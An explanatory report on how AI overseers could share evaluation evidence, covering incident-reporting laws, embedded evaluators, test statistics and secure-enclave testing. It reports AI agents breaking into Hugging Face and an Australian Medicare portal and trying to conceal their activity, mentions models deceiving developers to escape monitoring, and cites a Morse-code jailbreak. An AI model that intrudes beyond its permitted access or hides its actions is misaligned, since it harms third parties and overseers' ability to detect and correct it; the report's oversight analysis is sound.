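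In February 2026 the network published its members' points of agreement on evaluating AI. They agree that evaluations need clear objectives, which often means gathering evidence for or against a particular claim. They also agree that evaluations should be transparent and reproducible, so that another laboratory can repeat a test and get the same result. But they have not settled what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). In July the network, abbreviated NAAIMES, published a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

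In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators report enough for others to understand their results, trust them and use them responsibly. This would help overseers avoid counting the same test twice when they combine reports. But the network's advice is not binding, and an institute that tested a model under a confidentiality agreement might not be able to follow it.

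### Laws that require reports

The European Union has the broadest compulsory system. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The company first sends a short report and adds detail later.

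California's law on frontier models, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the AI Office | without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| California, SB 53 | the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
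| New York, RAISE Act | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. California requires no outside audit, but it protects employees who report dangers, lets the public report incidents, and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. If a company reports nothing, authorities in all three places may find it hard to tell whether it had anything to report.

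How each law defines an incident matters at least as much as its reporting deadline. California's definition covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer could therefore have no clear duty to tell California if its AI agent broke into another company's computers.

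The EU has delayed by 16 months a separate set of duties for AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord sets no deadlines and doesn't require the companies to notify a regulator. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for companies to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and can't require companies to use them.

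### The channel between the United States and China

At a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The agreement doesn't settle how the channel would work. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wanted to know whether the text defines an incident, and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent and a market crash might all qualify as incidents.

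Each government would first have to learn of incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no such federal requirement. China's government has wide powers over its technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that it divides AI oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

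Even with a working channel, each government would struggle to tell whether the other's messages were true. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese power station by accident, and Washington tells Beijing that nobody intended it. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the message alone would prove little. Washington would need to provide evidence Beijing could check, such as records of the agents' instructions. But those records might reveal how American models work, which Washington wants to keep from China. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

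Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of these or of when the two sides would negotiate them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has said publicly that the incident channel is working or that anyone has used it.

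### Shared summaries of the evidence

Overseers in different countries can also start from the same summary of published research, the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than a hundred experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. Policy writers already use the report as common ground. For example, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites it at the start of its criticism of current AI tests.

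The United Nations has set up a second group, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its first report came out in July 2026 and contained no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues explain that the chairs left them out because they thought recommending policies would politicise the panel's work on evidence. The panel thus tries to combine beliefs and leaves preferences to governments.

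Overseers A and B could both accept everything in such a report and still disagree about a release. The panel warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, but A and B would still have to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime.

Anyone can check these reports against the research they cite. But annual reports are too slow for reporting incidents, and they can't replace evidence that companies keep private. If most published tests come from the developers, even a careful summary of them will leave out what the developers left out. Governments that have all read the same summary also shouldn't treat each other's similar conclusions as independent confirmation.

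### Two incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into computer systems outside the company. Two of the break-ins show how slowly information can reach the people who need it. One was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and the other was at a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
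|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | July 11 to 13 | June |
| OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible | July 20 | August |
| The victim had certainly learned of the access | by July 16, when it disclosed the attack | September 10, when the government was told |

OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack on August 26.

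In both cases, OpenAI was slow to detect what its agents had done. It took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to identify the agents responsible, even though there were nearly 700 of them and the attack happened during a safety exercise. VOA reports that the agents tried to conceal their activity. OpenAI took at least one month, and possibly three, to detect what its agents had done with the Medicare portal.

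In the July attack, Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, and OpenAI had records of its agents' activity. The two kinds of evidence were complements, like the facts about the river and the dam in the evacuation task. OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face went public. The announcement may have prompted OpenAI to look, though the timing doesn't prove it. If Hugging Face had kept quiet to protect its reputation, OpenAI might have taken longer.

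A company can report only what it has noticed. Every deadline in the European code and the two state laws starts only after someone has discovered an incident or its cause, so none of them would have shortened the nine days. If the European code's five-day limit applied to the July attack, OpenAI's first report would have been due by July 25. The full public account came 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents, which may be reasonable for a careful investigation. METR and Redwood added outside scrutiny, but their report probably had to rely on many of the same records as OpenAI's, so the two reports are not fully independent evidence.

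The Medicare case looks more like a failure to report. The Australian government learned of the access 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what its agent had done, but the government could have used an early, incomplete warning to check its systems. The government also couldn't infer anything from OpenAI's silence, since it had no reason to think there was something to disclose.

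The European and American laws would not have closed this gap, because they require reports to the AI Office and to state agencies, not to an Australian ministry. Under the Forum's scheme, too, reporting means telling an authority, and the affected party is involved only as part of the response. When the victim is a foreign government, someone has to decide whether the company should contact it directly or go through the company's own government.

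Other disputes began once the facts were public. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Part of this dispute is about facts, such as what happened in the other 79 incidents. A lawsuit can help establish them, because a court can order a company to hand over documents it would not have shared voluntarily. But the dispute is also about how much growth a company should give up for a little more safety, which is a question about aims.

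National politicians disagree more widely. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" and opposes international rules that might hold it back. They may differ on how likely a disaster is, how much losing the lead over China would matter, or both. A faster report from OpenAI could have helped Australia protect its portal, but it would not have settled what Congress should do about AI.

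### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how a company supervises its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

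Anthropic was the first AI developer to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun work with this access. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help criminals and some was commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

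Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes what Anthropic shares with METR. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and they don't normally see how the models are designed. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to black out passages only if they fall into narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks too much was blacked out.

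If METR announces that it had to cut an important passage, readers can become more suspicious even though they haven't seen it. An evaluator inside the company can also find out how many tests the company ran.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four groups, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

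The access is narrower than many researchers expected. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee who had noticed a problem might hesitate to raise it under that rule.

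OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Like METR at Anthropic, Apollo has won the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), so readers will at least be able to judge how much to trust a reassuring report from Apollo.

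Both programmes are voluntary, and neither company has to let evaluators stay. Evaluators may also have a financial reason to be lenient. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to be one of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody with significant other business with a company should evaluate it. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled.

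METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but confidentiality limits what it can combine from the two. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. If recognising a danger required evidence from both companies, METR could have staff with access to each part and still be unable to put the parts together.

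## How information sharing among AI overseers could be designed

Suppose that overseers A and B want to pool their evidence about an unreleased AI model and then decide together whether to allow its release. They could do this in six steps:

1. Fix the question and the test.
2. Share evidence together with its source.
3. Protect the secrets of the developer and of each overseer.
4. Check each other's reports.
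5. Publish a joint estimate and any disagreement that remains.
6. Decide by a rule that they chose in advance.

Researchers and governments have proposed many parts of this design. Their order is an inference from the theory of combining beliefs and preferences. Overseers can't combine results until they know how much weight to give each one, and they may still disagree after combining them.

### Fixing the question and the test

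A and B could combine their results because they knew their tests' error rates. In practice, evaluators usually report a score instead of error rates. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from the international network of government institutes, tells evaluators to define in advance exactly what they are measuring, to score every model by the same criteria, and to check automated scoring against human judgement. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still not know how much a result should change anyone's probability.

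Even a useless test can score well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined a benchmark in which AI models judge whether records of other AI systems' behaviour are unsafe. About 53% of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 AI models compared. Its verdicts would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because it gives the same answer whether a record is safe or not.

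Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to work out the value of a clean result, in which no test prompt produces a harmful answer. Suppose a dangerous model would respond harmfully to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. After n independent prompts without a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

(0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ

A negative result from A's or B's test has a ratio of 1/4. The table uses Kaur's formula to show how many clean prompts would give the same ratio.

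| Harmful answers from a dangerous model | From an acceptable model | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 276 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,771 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | about 277,000 |

Benchmarks of ordinary size are therefore weak evidence against rare but catastrophic behaviour. At the rates in the first row, getting exactly one harmful answer from 520 prompts is evidence against the model being dangerous. The ratio is about 0.15, because a dangerous model should have produced about five.

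Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the rates in the second row. If an attack succeeds on 90% of both kinds of model, overseers learn nothing from its failure. They should therefore ask how often an attack succeeds on each kind.

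### Sharing evidence with its source

Suppose A's own test is positive, and B and another overseer each report a negative result. If A treats the three results as independent, its probability of danger falls to 0.06 and it accepts the release. But if both negatives come from a single evaluation by the developer, A should count them as one result. Its probability of danger is then 0.2, and it should oppose the release.

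Existing proposals for evaluation reports would help A notice the overlap. In its guidance, Canada's ISED asks evaluators to describe their data, the model's version and settings, and any conflict of interest. The network's members also agree that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form for recording an evaluation's context. The theory of pooling suggests also recording who first produced the data and how many other tests the evaluator ran.

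Overseers could compare hashes to find some overlaps in their data without revealing it. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Identical files give identical hashes, and nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash. If two institutes publish the hashes of their datasets and the hashes match, they have used the same data. This catches only exact copies, so a developer could avoid detection by giving each institute a slightly different version.

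### What Britain and the United States could share

Evidence about a model often contains sensitive information. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with the rest of the international network. She asks whether each kind of information includes company secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones.

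| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | lessons from running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | early research, risk estimates, detailed test methods, test results once the model is public |
| Keep from the full network for now | test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, cyber incidents at AI companies |

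Thurnherr expects several benefits from sharing. If institutes agree on standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the most lenient country. Openness may also earn the trust of countries that have no leading developers of their own, and their institutes can help with research instead of repeating it.

The risks of sharing come mainly from leaks. Companies that cooperate voluntarily may stop if their secrets spread, and a hostile group could learn from leaked test results which dangerous uses are worth pursuing. An institute may also find it harder to correct a strategy once it has shared it with others.

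A and B need results from before a release to decide about it, and those results fall in Thurnherr's last category. She allows that two trusted allies could share them directly. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, similarly suggest that methods for testing national-security risks might go only to countries that already share intelligence. But even allies have their own aims. The American institute, CAISI (2026), promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

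Evaluators also need enough access to test a model well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels:

- **Black-box access.** Evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, and receive little information about the model.
- **Grey-box access.** They also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information.
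- **White-box access.** They can examine the whole model and retrain it, and receive comprehensive information.

Deeper access should help evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities. Suppose it let B's test catch 95% of dangerous models instead of 80%, without raising more false alarms. A negative result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.8, or 1/16, making it as strong as two independent negative results from the old test.

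Deeper access also exposes more information about a model. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees enough of its next-word probabilities can work out details of its size and design. They suggest precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of evaluators' activity, and supervised rooms for reading documents. Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

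### Testing a model without seeing it

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) study arrangements that let people use information for an approved purpose and no other. For example, a dog that sniffs luggage for explosives can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. Documents rarely limit the use of information in this way. A driver's licence that proves someone's age also shows their address, and anyone who receives a copy of a file can pass it on. An inspector could read the file on everyone's behalf, but someone would then have to oversee the inspector.

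Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, apply the idea to AI testing. The developer wants to keep its model secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. Both put their secrets into a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running. A test then proceeds as follows:

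1. The developer or the evaluator rents a computer with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both obtain the signed hash and compare it with the hash of the software they expect. Any change to the software would change the hash.
3. The developer uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and scoring program.
4. Each reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided that a checking program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, such as arithmetic, that can't send data out.
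5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

In a pilot, Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an organisation that makes AI benchmarks, and from Singapore's institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the British institute that used a public model and public questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect. Encryption now adds less than 5% to the computing work, and legal agreements and code review take more effort.

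The method still requires trust. A chip manufacturer and a cloud company could defeat it by colluding. In the pilot, Google had developed the model, ran the cloud computer and verified the enclave's signed statements. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. For now, evaluators have to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work at Google, disclose these weaknesses and plan to address them.

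Even a perfect enclave would prove only that certain software ran on the data it received. The developer might upload a safer model than the one it later releases. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could confirm that a test ran on the relevant model. But such hardware cannot establish that the test questions measure real danger, or that the model would behave the same way outside a test. The enclave also would not show whether the developer had run other tests with worse results and not disclosed them.

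The pooled answer can also reveal a private test result. Suppose an enclave combines A's and B's results and outputs only the pooled probability of danger. If A's test is positive, A can infer that B's was negative if the output is 0.2, or positive if it is 0.8. Encryption can't prevent this, because A needs only the output and its own test result. If many institutes took part, the output would reveal less about any one of them.

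### Checking the reports

A second institute that repeats a test can catch a mistake or a lucky result, but it must allow for ordinary variation. In an example from ISED, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If another institute used similar questions and found 78%, the two results would be compatible.

Repeating a test won't reveal results that someone has hidden. An inspector who examines the original records might find them, and a large enough penalty would then deter B from lying. Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's do at Anthropic, might find them too.

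The international network has some experience with joint testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, the third without the United States. The third exercise tested AI agents for cybersecurity risks, and for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the exercise was mainly meant to learn how to test agents, so its results are weak evidence of how safe the models were.

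*Safer together*, an article on an OECD website, suggests that institutes could recognise each other's evaluations, so that a model that passed a test in one country would not need to repeat it in nine others. This would save money, but the network would have one piece of evidence instead of a possible ten. The article also warns that an institute could suffer if it relied on a partner whose government later stopped cooperating. Repeating at least the tests for the most serious dangers would make sense.

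### Publishing an estimate and deciding

After checking the results, overseers could publish how far the evidence moves the odds separately from their prior probabilities. Suppose overseer C joins A and B, and both tests are positive. All three agree that the evidence multiplies the odds of danger by 16. A and B each started with a probability of 0.2 and now give 0.8, while C started at 0.77 and now gives 0.98. If they published only the average, 0.86, readers would not learn that the overseers agree about the tests and differ only in their priors.

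The estimate should not include a judgement of how much risk is acceptable. Adan and colleagues call that a normative question and would leave it outside the network's work. Thurnherr accepts that each country may want to set its own risk thresholds, but thinks institutes should seek consensus on how likely a harmful event is. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) compares shared definitions to a measuring stick, on which each country can choose the point that suits its tolerance for risk.

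Now suppose A's test is positive and B's is negative. The tests have known error rates and use separate data, an inspector has checked the records, and A and B publish a joint estimate of 0.2. A still opposes the release and B still accepts it. The first five steps cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much risk to take.

A and B could settle this case before either knows its test result. The table shows what each can expect on average under different rules. If they share their results, they always release the model after two negatives and block it after two positives, as both would want. The trials are the two limited releases that A and B considered when they bargained.

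| Arrangement | If the tests disagree | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, release needs both to approve | A's own test decides | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| Sharing, either can veto | block | 0.44 | 1.52 |
| Sharing, joint threshold of 0.27 | release | 0.12 | 2.16 |
| Sharing, with the narrow trial | narrow trial | 0.60 | 1.78 |
| Sharing, with the wide trial | wide trial | 0.54 | 1.90 |

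If A can veto the release, B ends up worse off by sharing its test, while A ends up worse off if they use the joint threshold. The narrow trial, which was Nash's solution when blocking was the fallback, leaves B slightly worse off here than if nobody shared anything. Only the wide trial makes both better off. The rule used in the last step can therefore determine whether an overseer is willing to share evidence.

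B would still have a reason to lie. When its test is positive and A's is negative, a full release is worth 2 to B and the wide trial only 1.2, so the overseers would still need to check each other's reports. With other utilities, there might be no rule that both overseers prefer to keeping their tests private. In that case, a law or the body that funds them could require them to share.

### Aviation, nuclear inspection and climate science

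Other fields have shared sensitive or disputed evidence for decades. Three of their arrangements resemble parts of the design.

| | What it collects | Why parties cooperate | Where the comparison with AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (United States) | confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, controllers and other staff | people who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty | there are few leading AI developers, so removing names may not hide who reported |
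| International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards | countries' declarations of nuclear material, which inspectors check | treaty duties, access to civilian nuclear technology, and reassurance about neighbours | AI models are easy to copy and have no agreed unit of danger |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | published research, which volunteer scientists assess | governments help approve the summaries and don't commit themselves to any policy | much of the important evidence about AI is private and soon out of date |

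The aviation system grew out of a failure to share news of a near miss. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their instructions. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, has collected reports of near misses and removed the names before sharing them. Employees of AI companies might also report problems more freely to a body with no power over their employer. Companies are harder to reassure, because they fear their rivals as well as the regulator.

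Nuclear inspectors check countries' declarations by measuring material, sealing containers and watching sites with cameras. But in the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider access, including to sites that countries had not declared. An AI overseer that tests only the models a company offers could likewise miss models the company hasn't disclosed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also doesn't require inspections in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. These include the United States and China, where an AI inspectorate would have most of its work.

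The climate panel comes closest to the fifth step. Its scientists give probability words numerical meanings, such as at least 66% for "likely", and state how confident they are in their findings. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which helps them accept the results but lets their interests affect the text. In 2014, they removed from one summary the figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. A and B would do better to bargain over the decision only after their scientists have published the estimate.

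### The risks of sharing

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of ten institutes has an independent 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance that at least one will leak it is 18%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. An institute can keep its method secret and share only the result and the test's error rates. The recipients must then take the error rates on trust, unless someone outside the institute has checked them.

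Competition law is a problem mainly when companies share information directly with each other. If rival developers exchanged release dates, or agreed to hold back a kind of model until they all had better safeguards, competition authorities might treat them as a cartel. They might be right to, since a company that had fallen behind would gain from a joint delay. A public body could instead collect reports from each company and tell the others only what they need to fix a flaw. Legislators could also grant a limited exemption, as the US Congress did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption for AI developers could cover flaws and safeguards but exclude prices and release dates.

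Sharing can also spread mistakes. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" in which institutes stop checking each other's methods. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models. Three such tests, if independent, would all miss the same model only 0.8% of the time, but three institutes that shared one test would still miss it 20% of the time. The Singapore Consensus describes an AI system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. Institutes could all have missed this flaw if they had used the same list of plain English questions. Institutes could standardise how they report results while each designs some of its own questions before seeing anyone else's.

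An overseer that prefers the present situation may also ask for more evidence just to prolong it. After two negative tests, A and B put the probability of danger at 0.015. A third test of the same kind couldn't change either overseer's decision, because even a positive result would raise the probability only to 0.06. If the first two tests give different results, a third is worth considering, since A would accept the release after a negative result. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

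Overseers could require anyone who asks for another test to name such a result. They could also set a date when their agreed rule takes effect, even if the test is unfinished. Without a deadline, A has little reason to hurry while the model stays blocked, and B has little reason to hurry if the company has already released it.
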